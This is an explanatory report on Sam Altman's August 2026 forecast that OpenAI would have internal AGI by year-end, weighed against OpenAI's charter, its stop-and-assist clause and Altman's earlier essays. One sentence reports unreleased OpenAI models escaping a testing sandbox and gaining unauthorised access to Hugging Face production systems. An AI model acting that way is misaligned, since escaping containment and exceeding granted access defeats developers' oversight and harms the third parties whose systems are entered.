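# Sam Altman's Statement That OpenAI Will Have AGI by the End of 2026, Compared With His Earlier Timeline Claims

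## What Altman told TIME in August 2026

In August 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told TIME that by the end of the year the company would have an internal system that he would call AGI, or artificial general intelligence. An internal system is a model that a company uses but has not released to the public. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Altman had been writing and talking about the arrival of such systems for more than a decade, while OpenAI called the timing uncertain in its 2018 charter.

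Altman was running Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up investor, when he and others founded OpenAI. They announced it in December 2015 and began work the next month. In a tenth-anniversary post (OpenAI, 2025), he remembered the early staff as "15 nerds sitting around trying to figure out how to make progress". The company's stated mission is to "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity", so a claim that AGI is months away implies that OpenAI is close to building the technology it exists to build.

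Generality distinguishes AGI from programs that can beat the best humans only at chess. As TIME explained in an earlier article on Altman, an AGI could manage a complex coding project from start to finish, use insights from biology to solve an engineering problem, or write a Pulitzer-worthy novel. Fortune (2025) defined AGI as able to do any intellectual task that a human can. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers have never agreed on one threshold, and a system could meet one of these definitions but not another.

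Superintelligence is a stronger term than AGI, and refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans, or human organisations, at most intellectual work. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI has talked of a system more intelligent than all humans put together. In an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt, Altman spoke more plainly of models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). The boundary between AGI and superintelligence is blurry, since a machine that proves a theorem no mathematician could prove already does something humans cannot. Altman's statement to TIME about the end of 2026 was only about AGI.

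### The interview and the Astra demonstrations

*Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), which TIME published on 26 August, drew on long interviews with OpenAI's leaders. One of the fullest accounts of their remarks outside TIME is 董's Chinese-language article *OpenAI押注Astra* ("OpenAI bets on Astra"), written for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. It relays remarks by Altman and other executives, including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president; Mark Chen, the chief research officer; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist; and Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend.

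Much of the conversation was about Astra, OpenAI's next large model, which was then unreleased. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had announced it a few weeks earlier, along with solutions to ten unsolved mathematical problems. In early August Altman showed it to a group of important business customers. Sixteen AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, divided a research-level mathematics problem among themselves and combined their work into a proof. Astra also operated ordinary desktop software, moving between applications to create and edit content so quickly that it startled the people watching. Altman called its computer use superhuman and very fast, and said it was among the things that had most impressed his staff.

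Pachocki said that, given a research paper or an idea for an experiment, Astra could run the experiment in OpenAI's own codebase and return the results, a job that had previously taken a human researcher a week. He considered this to meet OpenAI's target for the year, a system that does the work of a junior AI researcher.

Altman expected Astra's largest effect to come from discovery. He told TIME that it would be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and added, "That's a very AGI-like thing." eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) has both quotations in English. Altman was predicting what a model would do when few outsiders had yet used it. A demonstration for customers can show that a system is able to do a task, but it gives little idea of how often the system fails at that task or how it performs on tasks the host did not choose.

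At the time of the interviews, OpenAI had lost ground to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had passed $65 billion against about $40 billion for OpenAI, and Altman admitted to "some missteps". Unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, and gained unauthorised access to production systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded by slowing or freezing some research and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff on 19 August that OpenAI would list its shares in 2027 or sooner if business kept accelerating.

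### The wording of the year-end statement

The wording of the sentence that drew the most attention is less certain than that of the remarks about invention, because accounts differ on who would call the system AGI. eWeek reported that Altman expected an internal system "the company would call AGI" by the end of 2026. According to 董, Altman said that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that he himself would be willing to call AGI. Two later accounts agree with 董 on this. *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes a system that he calls AGI, and the blog of MindStudio, a software vendor, describes one that "he would describe using that term."

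None of the four writers puts the forecast in quotation marks as Altman's words, so their accounts support a paraphrase at most. The version with "he" is better supported and appears in two languages. But all four were retelling the same TIME interview, so their agreement is evidence of what Heath printed and adds no independent evidence of what Altman said.

Altman also said that OpenAI was not quite there yet. 董, 钛媒体 and MindStudio all include this qualification, while eWeek leaves it out. Altman already had Astra when he spoke and had shown it to customers, so the qualification implies that Astra, as of August 2026, fell short of his own standard for AGI, even though he expected its inventions to be "AGI-like". He was probably forecasting something better by December, either a later model or an improved Astra, but none of these accounts has him specifying which.

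Some retellings changed the claim. AInauten's *OpenAI Plans to Release Astra AGI System by the End Of 2026*, which passed on a story from Geeky Gadgets, described the internal system as a product with a launch date and identified it as Astra. Altman had not promised a launch date or that the system would be Astra. A company can hold a model for months before releasing it, or never release it, so OpenAI could have the system by the end of 2026 without releasing it by then.

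### Five elements of the claim

Altman was specific about the date in his AGI forecast but vague about most of its other elements: the event he was predicting, his degree of confidence, the definition of AGI, and who decides whether the event has happened. Forecasters often leave at least one of these five elements unstated.

Altman's forecast is that OpenAI will "have" a system, which is a lower bar than selling one or seeing one change the economy. It might mean a finished model that staff use every day, or a partly trained version that has done well on internal tests. The forecast could also come true without the model passing OpenAI's safety review for releases. OpenAI's executives declined to estimate when Astra would clear that review, although it was released eight days later. The word "internal" partly explains why Altman was more willing to give a date for AGI than his colleagues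 were to give one for a product launch.

Altman's deadline for AGI is 31 December 2026. One line of 董's article gives the end of 2025, but this is evidently a slip, because the same article elsewhere has the end of the current year. The horizon, meaning the time between a prediction and the date it names, was 127 days from publication. Unlike most AGI predictions, this one falls due soon enough for people to remember it. As of early December 2026, the deadline has not passed. Altman named it while OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold, so either he did not think the year-end system depended on that run or he expected the pause to be brief.

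It is unclear how confident Altman was, because he gave no probability and the reports word his claim differently. eWeek and MindStudio wrote that he "expects" such a system, while the two Chinese accounts say that OpenAI will have one. Someone who expects something might think it 60 or 95 per cent likely. A failed forecast would count heavily against Altman if he meant 95 per cent but little if he meant 60, and without a number, nobody can tell afterwards which he meant.

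eWeek and 董 both present the charter's economic test, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, alongside the forecast, but neither reports Altman saying that he had this test in mind. His remark about Astra suggests a different test, the ability to invent. A system could meet one test without meeting the other. If it proved new theorems every week but could not run an accounts department for a month without supervision, it would be inventing things that matter but fall well short of the economic test. Another system might do the accounts and most other office jobs without ever having an original idea. 钛媒体 also noted that Altman hedged by calling invention "AGI-like", which commits him to less than calling it AGI.

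If the system is one that Altman "would call" AGI, then Altman is the judge and, strictly speaking, he is forecasting his own future opinion. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, contrasts this personal judgement with the charter's definition, which an outsider could in principle check against the work that people are paid to do. eWeek's version, with the company as judge, would be a little more demanding, because a company's leaders can disagree. OpenAI's leaders soon seemed to disagree. When the company released Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

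The secrecy of an internal system makes the problem worse. 钛媒体 objected that OpenAI could announce this milestone without any customer, regulator or competitor verifying it. Its proposed test for the end of 2026 is stricter and would require OpenAI to point to an internal system that clearly beats humans on a broad set of economically valuable tasks, with someone independent choosing the sample. Altman did not accept any such condition. That would be the obvious way to check his opinion, though it would apply the charter's definition and might miss whatever he meant about invention.

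Altman's claim can still fail, though it would take Altman, or a good deal of later evidence, to establish that it had. Outsiders sometimes learn about internal systems. At the start of August, Wallstreetcn carried a report that OpenAI was demonstrating Astra to American regulators. A model that exists in December may also be released the following spring, when outsiders can judge what OpenAI had. And Altman does not seem ready to call just any system AGI, since he did not say in August that OpenAI had AGI, though it already had Astra.

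### What Chen and Brockman said

Two of Altman's colleagues also offered measures of progress in the same article. Chen estimated that OpenAI was 80 per cent of the way to AGI. This is in some ways less exact than Altman's statement, since it gives no date and no unit. 钛媒体 complained that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the denominator. The figure could be a share of the abilities on some internal list, a share of the research problems, or just a feeling.

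Taken literally, Chen's figure is hard to reconcile with Altman's deadline. OpenAI started work in January 2016. If it had covered 80 per cent of the distance at a steady pace in the ten years and eight months since, the remaining 20 per cent would take until the spring of 2029. To finish by the end of 2026, it would have to move seven to eight times as fast as its average so far. That is possible, because few people think progress in AI has been steady, and Pachocki talked in the same article about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps run the experiments that produce stronger AI, which then speeds up the next round. But Chen's figure supports the year-end date only if one also assumes an acceleration of about that size, and it would fit a forecast of 2028 just as well.

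Brockman suggested more loosely that in two years people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. (MindStudio attributes a similar remark to Altman, but 董 and 钛媒体 both attribute it to Brockman.) He named no threshold and left the judgment to people in 2028. The idea is reasonable, because if abilities arrive one at a time, with no single day on which a machine becomes general, people may only be able to date the change afterwards. In that case, "not quite there yet" and "this was when it happened" could both be fair descriptions of the summer of 2026.

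On the day of Astra's release, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) observed in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman and Altman were both already describing the moment as if looking back from the future. He doubted that everything would change at a single point. If he is right, it is odd to set a deadline for AGI, and the end of 2026 is the date by which Altman expected to be comfortable using the word.

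## What OpenAI's charter says about the timing of AGI

OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, published its charter on 9 April 2018 to set out the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. The charter gives no date for AGI, and only two passages bear on timing. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain" but that the charter would guide it throughout AGI's development. Later in the document, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project that came close to AGI first.

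### The text of 2018

The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is demanding because systems must outperform people rather than match them, and success at a few prestigious tasks is not enough. It is also loose, because OpenAI did not explain whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work such as nursing and plumbing counts. If physical work counts, the test is much harder for a model that works only through a computer. The definition depends only on what systems can do, so a model that OpenAI kept to itself could in principle meet it.

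The promise about rivals, usually called the stop-and-assist clause, appears under the heading "Long-term safety". OpenAI was worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause follows from OpenAI's stated mission. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

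OpenAI's charter records what the organisation promised in public, but it is poor evidence of when OpenAI expected AGI. Many people inside and outside the organisation gave feedback on it, and someone who expected AGI in 2025 could have accepted the word "uncertain" as easily as someone who expected it in 2060. The two-year trigger is also poor evidence, because it describes how close a rival must be, not when any rival would get there. Nine days after the charter came out, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that AI measurement and forecasting was one of the three areas he would concentrate on (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). His testimony shows that OpenAI thought forecasting mattered, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had a forecast.

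### What has changed since 2018

The charter's text has hardly changed. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison compared versions of OpenAI's web pages and reported that the charter has stayed the same since at least March 2019. That is true of the definition he quotes, but the page's opening line has changed. In January 2023 it still began "We're releasing a charter", and by August 2026 it began "Our Charter describes the principles". The uncertainty sentence and the stop-and-assist clause were the same in both versions.

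The charter's legal position has changed more than its wording. Under OpenAI's old structure, a nonprofit controlled a for-profit company whose operating agreement put the mission and the charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2024 news emerged that OpenAI planned to replace this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. *Follow up*, published by the opposing campaign Not For Private Gain, listed the stop-and-assist commitment among the safeguards at stake and gave its fate as "unknown". In May 2025 OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* accused a different group of critics of "serious misconceptions" about, among other things, its commitment to its founding principles.

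The attorneys general of California and Delaware settled the matter that October by agreeing not to oppose a revised plan that left the nonprofit in control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new corporation to publish the charter and describes it as containing the principles the corporation "will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's attorney general obtained a slightly stronger commitment, that the corporation would use those principles as well as display them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A table in Not For Private Gain's *November update* therefore listed the stop-and-assist commitment as kept, "along with rest of the OpenAI Charter". The table also listed a loss that may matter more, which is that the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI once OpenAI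 had developed it.

These agreements give the charter more standing than an ordinary web page, but they do little to stop OpenAI from rewriting it. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's mission, but the memorandum has no equivalent rule for the charter. The memorandum does require notice of some changes to a "Delaware charter", but that is the corporation's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI also promised Delaware advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, though it is unclear whether a new version of the charter would count as one.

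OpenAI has added a second set of principles without changing the charter. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability as the principles that guide OpenAI's work. It restates the mission but does not mention the charter or repeat the promise to stop competing. Altman came closest to that promise in a passage on resilience, where he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is weaker than the charter's clause because it has no trigger and does not require OpenAI to give up its own project. It is broader in one way, because it could apply when several laboratories are level.

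The charter is best described as still in force but no longer the document OpenAI uses to explain itself. It was still on OpenAI's site four months after Altman's essay appeared, and the two attorneys general had made it a condition of their consent. OpenAI never announced that it was withdrawing the clause, and Altman promised in the essay to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Some readers still took the new principles as a replacement. *Their principles*, a Substack post, contrasts the "2018 charter" with the "new version" and correctly counts twelve mentions of AGI in the old text and two in the new. The post is right that the emphasis has moved away from AGI as a single event. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guided its work, and these were the ones from April.

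### Whether the year-end statement contradicts the charter

Altman's forecast of an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026 fits poorly with OpenAI's charter, which calls the timeline uncertain. The simplest explanation is that the sentence about uncertainty described how things looked in 2018 and is now out of date. The surrounding text supports this. The line before it mentions a strategy that OpenAI had refined "over the past two years", which can only mean 2016 to 2018. The final paragraph says that OpenAI "today" publishes most of its AI research, which suited a nonprofit laboratory better than it suits a company that keeps the workings of its main products secret. Nobody seems to have kept these sentences up to date with OpenAI's views.

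OpenAI has, however, had opportunities to remove the sentence. It reworded the opening line sometime after January 2023 but left the uncertainty sentence, two lines later, unchanged. In 2025 it agreed to keep publishing the charter. This is only modest evidence that OpenAI still held the view, because the attorneys general were concerned with the principles, and the uncertainty sentence is in the introduction. It is also hard to say that events have overtaken the sentence, because the main change is in what Altman and his colleagues believe, based on systems that outsiders had barely seen when he spoke. OpenAI may well be less uncertain than it was in 2018, but the date could still be wrong.

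Another possibility is that there was never any conflict, because a forecast is a statement of probability. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 31 December at 80 per cent is confident but still uncertain. The charter evidently allows for both, since it calls the timeline uncertain and then, a few paragraphs later, proposes to act on a better-than-even chance within two years. That proposal assumes that someone will one day be able to make such an estimate well enough to justify abandoning OpenAI's own project.

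Altman's forecast is logically consistent with the charter's description of the timeline as uncertain, but so is any forecast made with less than complete certainty, however near its date. The consistency therefore does not show whether OpenAI's view has changed. In ordinary speech, calling a timeline uncertain warns people against relying on a date, and Altman gave a date. The degree of uncertainty also matters, because someone who thinks AGI will arrive between 2025 and 2070 is far less certain about the timing than someone who is unsure whether it will be December or March, although both can truthfully call the timeline uncertain. Altman could have removed the difficulty by giving a probability, as the charter's clause invites.

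The two statements may also be about different things. The charter's timeline is for systems that pass its economic test, but Altman's remarks about invention suggest that he had a different test in mind for what he would call AGI. If so, he could be right about December even if the date of AGI in the charter's sense remained as uncertain as ever.

The charter's definition of AGI is the only one OpenAI has published with any official standing, and Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. When he told a magazine that OpenAI would soon have AGI, he had reason to expect readers to understand the term as OpenAI defines it. He could have said so if he meant something less. If he did mean something less, reaching it would not show that OpenAI had built the AGI its mission is about.

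The sentence's age best explains why it is still in the charter, and the point about probability is enough to show that Altman's statement does not flatly contradict it. The difference in definitions matters most in practice, because OpenAI's promises in the charter apply to AGI as the charter defines it.

### Applying the stop-and-assist clause

If AGI is months away, as Altman suggested, OpenAI itself probably meets the two-year condition, provided that he thought his forecast more likely than not to succeed and was using something like the charter's definition. But the clause commits OpenAI to act only when a rival is close to AGI, and the charter includes no request for rivals to make the same promise. Altman's claim that OpenAI was on the verge of AGI also implied, whether or not he meant it to, that OpenAI had no rival to yield to.

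Altman's forecast implies that a serious competitor may have met the numerical part of the charter's trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If Altman thought in late August 2026 that OpenAI would more likely than not have AGI by 31 December, then a rival making the same progress up to nineteen months behind would have a better-than-even chance of getting there by the end of July 2028, just inside the two years. Anthropic, whose revenue had overtaken OpenAI's by the time of the interview, is the obvious candidate, although revenue is a poor measure of how close a laboratory is to AGI.

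Whether the rest of the clause is satisfied depends on the words "before we do". They could mean that the rival must be on course to finish first, in which case a competitor nineteen months behind does not count. They could also mean that the rival must come close before OpenAI does, in which case the first project inside the two-year window has the stronger claim even if OpenAI later catches up. Neither meaning covers two laboratories that enter the window together. A race without time for safety precautions is most likely in that situation, and OpenAI gave the risk of such a race as its reason for writing the clause.

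Someone who wanted OpenAI to yield would do better to argue from the clause's purpose than from its trigger. The charter says OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity and treats helping others to succeed as a way of fulfilling the mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman making the same point more bluntly: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If the leading laboratories are close together and each has said that AGI could be dangerous, two of them would have more time for precautions if they worked together instead of racing. On this argument, most of that benefit would be lost by the time a rival was clearly ahead.

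OpenAI could answer this from the same charter. The "Technical leadership" section says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The charter also promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and a merger of the two strongest projects would concentrate power more than competition between them does. OpenAI's leaders have moved towards this second argument. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that commercial competition speeds up progress, widens people's choices and "helps prevent a concentration of power". They proposed shared safety standards as a starting point for keeping people in control. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, had already called for public standards on when an AGI effort should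 stop a training run. Shared standards would bind every laboratory a little, while the charter's clause would bind only OpenAI, though much more tightly. Such standards may be a better way to slow a race, but they are not what OpenAI promised in 2018.

The charter does not define "value-aligned", which gives OpenAI another way out of the clause. If stated purposes were enough, several rivals would qualify. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI's commitment with Google DeepMind's mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and Anthropic's legal purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and finds them remarkably similar. She argues, however, that all these companies put money first when it conflicts with their missions. If she is right, that undermines the clause, because no rival would qualify for OpenAI's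 help and OpenAI would be unlikely to offer it.

The decision would fall to OpenAI, which alone made the promise, but it would have to negotiate terms with the rival. Since the restructuring, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. In its *Update* (September 2026), the campaign Not For Private Gain repeated its view that this duty was the most important concession the attorneys general had won. The duty would be crucial here because giving up the race would be ruinous for investors. The clause appears under "Long-term safety" and cites a lack of time for precautions, so there is a good case that it raises a safety question. A director who disagreed could call it a question of business strategy and take shareholders into account.

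The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, but ordering the company to help a competitor would be a larger step. That decision would more naturally go to the boards of the nonprofit and the corporation, which share almost all their members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, reports that only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors do not also sit on the corporation's board: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September. The other nine would have to judge, as directors of the nonprofit, whether the company they also direct should stop competing.

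The two attorneys general are the officials outside OpenAI best placed to raise the matter. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's are "all of humanity". She could ask OpenAI how it is using the charter's principles and why it has not invoked this one. To do more than ask, she would have to show that a particular rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious and had come close to AGI before OpenAI did, and the laboratories keep most of the evidence for that private. OpenAI could answer that the two-year figure was only a "typical" condition.

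## Altman's published essays, 2015 to 2025

Between 2015 and 2025 Altman signed nine essays that touch on when very capable AI would arrive. He did not name a year by which AGI would exist in any of them, unlike in his statement to TIME about the end of 2026. He came closest in June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he asked readers to consider how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020 (Altman, 2025). The years he did give mostly concern superintelligence or particular jobs that AI would learn to do.

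### From "decades away" to a ten-year schedule

Altman wrote *Machine intelligence*, a two-part blog post about what he called superhuman machine intelligence, while he was president of Y Combinator and before OpenAI existed. The second part appeared in the first week of March 2015, going by Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman wrote that the arrival of such a system was "extremely hard to put a timeframe on", and that it was hard to have a strong opinion on whether it was ten or one hundred years away. He thought self-improving software might appear to progress slowly and then suddenly go "vertical". But forty years of research had achieved little on learning and creativity, which seemed to be the hard parts. Because nobody understood how human intelligence worked, he thought the field could be completely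 off track or one algorithm away.

Altman was more definite in the sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, where he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away". In a footnote, he suggested how readers could make their own guess. They should assume a brain has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each neuron fires five times a second on average. That comes to about 500 trillion signals across synapses every second. They should then estimate when computers would have the memory and speed to simulate it, and also consider algorithms. He wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning had done better than he expected, but that unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data, was weaker. He did not calculate a year himself.

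Altman was probably sincere when he wrote "decades" in 2015. He had no AI company to promote, and he was urging governments to regulate a technology he considered probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. An earlier date would have made his case for regulation more urgent. If "decades" means at least two, his estimate was 2035 or later.

In December 2017, Altman wrote in *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley often discussed the year in which humans and machines will merge or, failing that, in which AI or a genetically enhanced species will surpass humans. "Most guesses seem to be between 2025 and 2075," he reported. This range summarises other people's guesses and is not Altman's own forecast of AGI. The merge he had in mind could also mean anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

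Altman himself thought the merge had already begun, with phones and social media feeds, and would probably happen "sooner than most people think". He also wrote that superhuman AI would happen unless humanity destroyed itself first, but he gave no date. The most surprising thing he had learned at OpenAI was how closely breakthroughs followed increases in computing power. He added that hardware was improving exponentially and that the number of talented people in the field was growing exponentially too. Four months later, OpenAI published the charter that calls the timeline uncertain.

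In *Moore's Law for Everything* (March 2021), Altman set out a schedule. He wrote that computer programs that can think would "read legal documents and give medical advice" in the next five years, do assembly-line work and "maybe even become companions" in the next decade, and do "almost everything", including making new scientific discoveries, in the decades after that. He hedged only the prediction about companions. The five years ended in March 2026, and the ten end in March 2031.

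Altman did not use the term AGI in these predictions, but he put a program that can do almost everything after 2031, and such a program would meet most definitions of AGI. The 2021 schedule is therefore the best of his written forecasts to compare with the year-end statement. If he was describing similar systems both times, he brought the date forward by at least four years between March 2021 and August 2026. The comparison is rough because "almost everything" seems to include physical work, and Altman could call a system AGI in December 2026 even if it can't do any.

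A year after publishing the schedule, Altman sounded less sure that anyone could make one. In April 2022, when OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2, a program that creates images from written descriptions, he wrote in a post that it was a reminder that "predictions about AI are very difficult to make". He said that a decade earlier most people had expected AI to affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour and perhaps one day creative work, but that the order now seemed to be reversed. He also wrote that Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, was "very far from being able to create a full program".

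### The two essays of 2023

Altman was most openly uncertain in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published on 24 February 2023, less than three months after it launched ChatGPT. He wrote that AGI "could happen soon or far in the future" and that progress "could hit a wall". He also said that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, which he thought was normal in a new field.

He was just as unsure whether takeoff, the progression from a first AGI to much more powerful successors, would be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were safest. They thought short timelines would make coordination easier and leave less of a "compute overhang", spare computing power that developers could suddenly use once they found the right method. A slow takeoff would give researchers time to learn by experiment how to make the systems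 safe.

Altman wrote "many of us", so he presumably shared this view. If so, he hoped AGI would come soon and also thought it might. People tend to overestimate the chances of what they hope for, which is a reason for some caution about his later, more confident statements.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI added a notice to the page that its information about the company's structure was out of date, but the notice did not mention timing. OpenAI has left "soon or far in the future" uncorrected on its website, along with the charter's sentence about uncertainty.

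In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that it was "conceivable" that within ten years, or by 22 May 2033, AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the biggest companies of 2023. They described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI", so if such systems could arrive by 2033, AGI could arrive earlier.

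The three founders committed themselves to very little by writing "conceivable", since a person can conceive of an event and still give it a 5 per cent chance. *Superintelligence*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, dropped the hedge in its headline, which had OpenAI telling readers that they had ten years to prepare. The article itself made a better point, that people in AI love making forecasts but cannot agree afterwards on whether they came true. The founders' comparison with a large corporation gives outsiders more to check than most such forecasts do. But they did not say whether they meant revenue, hours of work or something else, so two economists could easily reach different verdicts in 2033.

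### "A few thousand days"

Altman returned to superintelligence in *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), an essay dated 23 September 2024. He began with what people would be able to do "in the next couple of decades". Later he wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", and added that "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there". He set no limit on how much longer it might take.

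Some journalists kept this distinction better than others. Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* reported that the world "could be" that close. Windows Central later wrote that Altman had indicated superintelligence was "only" a few thousand days away. The artist Ben Grosser blacked out most of a printout of the essay. His version, *The Intelligence Age Altman Redacted by Grosser* (Grosser, 2024), leaves "I'm confident we'll get" legible but covers the number of days.

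The phrase gives different dates depending on how many thousands make a few. The table counts from the day the essay appeared.

| Number of days | End date | Years after the essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 June 2027 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 | 5.5 |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 | 8.2 |
| 4,000 | 6 September 2035 | 11.0 |
| 5,000 | 2 June 2038 | 13.7 |

Slashdot's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Anticipates Superintelligence In 'a Few Thousand Days'* (2024) explained the phrase by noting that one thousand days is roughly 2.7 years, which is too short because a few thousand is more than one thousand. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, gave figures for 2,000 and 5,000 days and called the phrase "pretty open-ended". Two to four thousand days is probably the most natural reading, and it covers March 2030 to September 2035. "In five to eleven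 years" would have meant the same thing but sounded less imminent.

Because the forecast is about superintelligence, it cannot confirm or contradict what Altman told TIME about AGI. The last day of 2026 is 829 days after the essay. If OpenAI reaches AGI on that day, superintelligence would follow a little over three years later if it arrives 2,000 days after the essay, and more than eight and a half years later if it arrives after 4,000. Either gap would allow for a fairly slow takeoff, which Altman considered safer. But AGI in 2029 would also fit the essay, so "a few thousand days" does not establish that Altman already expected AGI by 2026.

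### "We know how to build AGI"

Altman posted *Reflections* on 5 January 2025, California time. Much of it covers OpenAI's history, including the November 2023 weekend when the board fired him. Near the end, he wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

Altman claimed to know a method for building AGI, but he did not claim that OpenAI had used it yet. An organisation can know how to build something and still need years, money and equipment to do it. Altman made a similar point in the same essay when he recalled that OpenAI's founders had no idea they would need "such a crazy amount of capital". The claim is still substantial because, taken at face value, it means that OpenAI could reach AGI with techniques it already had or could foresee, without another fundamental discovery. In 2015 Altman had thought that the field might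 be one algorithm away or completely off track, and he now seemed to have ruled out the second possibility.

Elsewhere in *Reflections* he was more cautious, writing that there was "still so much we don't know" and that OpenAI expected more twists and turns in the development of AI. These remarks weaken his confident claim about AGI without contradicting it, because an unexpected turn could easily affect the plan for building AGI too.

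The phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" is also hard to interpret. By "we" Altman presumably meant OpenAI, whose best-known definition of AGI is the economic test in its charter, but he may have meant something looser, such as a machine about as capable as a person. The phrase makes AGI sound like an old goal that OpenAI was about to leave behind. Three sentences later, he wrote that the company was beginning to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

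Altman gave no date for AGI or superintelligence in *Reflections*. His only prediction for a specific year was that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change the output of companies. He was also "pretty confident" that within the next few years everyone would see what OpenAI saw. This is a forecast about what other people will believe, and it could come true before superintelligence exists.

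Several publications supplied the missing date. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* took the remark about the next few years to mean that superintelligence could arrive within them. Windows Central went further, writing that OpenAI "might be well beyond AGI". Two weeks after the essay appeared, Fortune reported growing rumours that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, which some fans had inferred from teasers posted by its employees. The same article attributed the phrase "a few thousand days" to *Reflections*, although Altman had written it in September. Counting from January would make every date in the table only 104 days later, but the mistake has a more serious effect because it gives *Reflections* a timeline that Altman left out.

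The main objection to Altman's January 2025 claim is that nobody outside OpenAI could test it, because he did not describe the method and the only conclusive proof of knowing how to build AGI is to build it. The year-end statement is easier to test because it has a deadline. If OpenAI has AGI by 31 December 2026, it will have taken just under two years to carry out a plan that Altman said it already had. If it does not, that will not prove the earlier claim wrong, since projects with a sound plan often run late. But each year of delay would make it more likely that the plan had lacked something important.

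### "The Gentle Singularity" and the tenth anniversary

On 10 June 2025 Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*. A singularity here is a point at which technological change becomes so rapid that life afterwards is hard to predict. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return. He also wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", but did not say how close.

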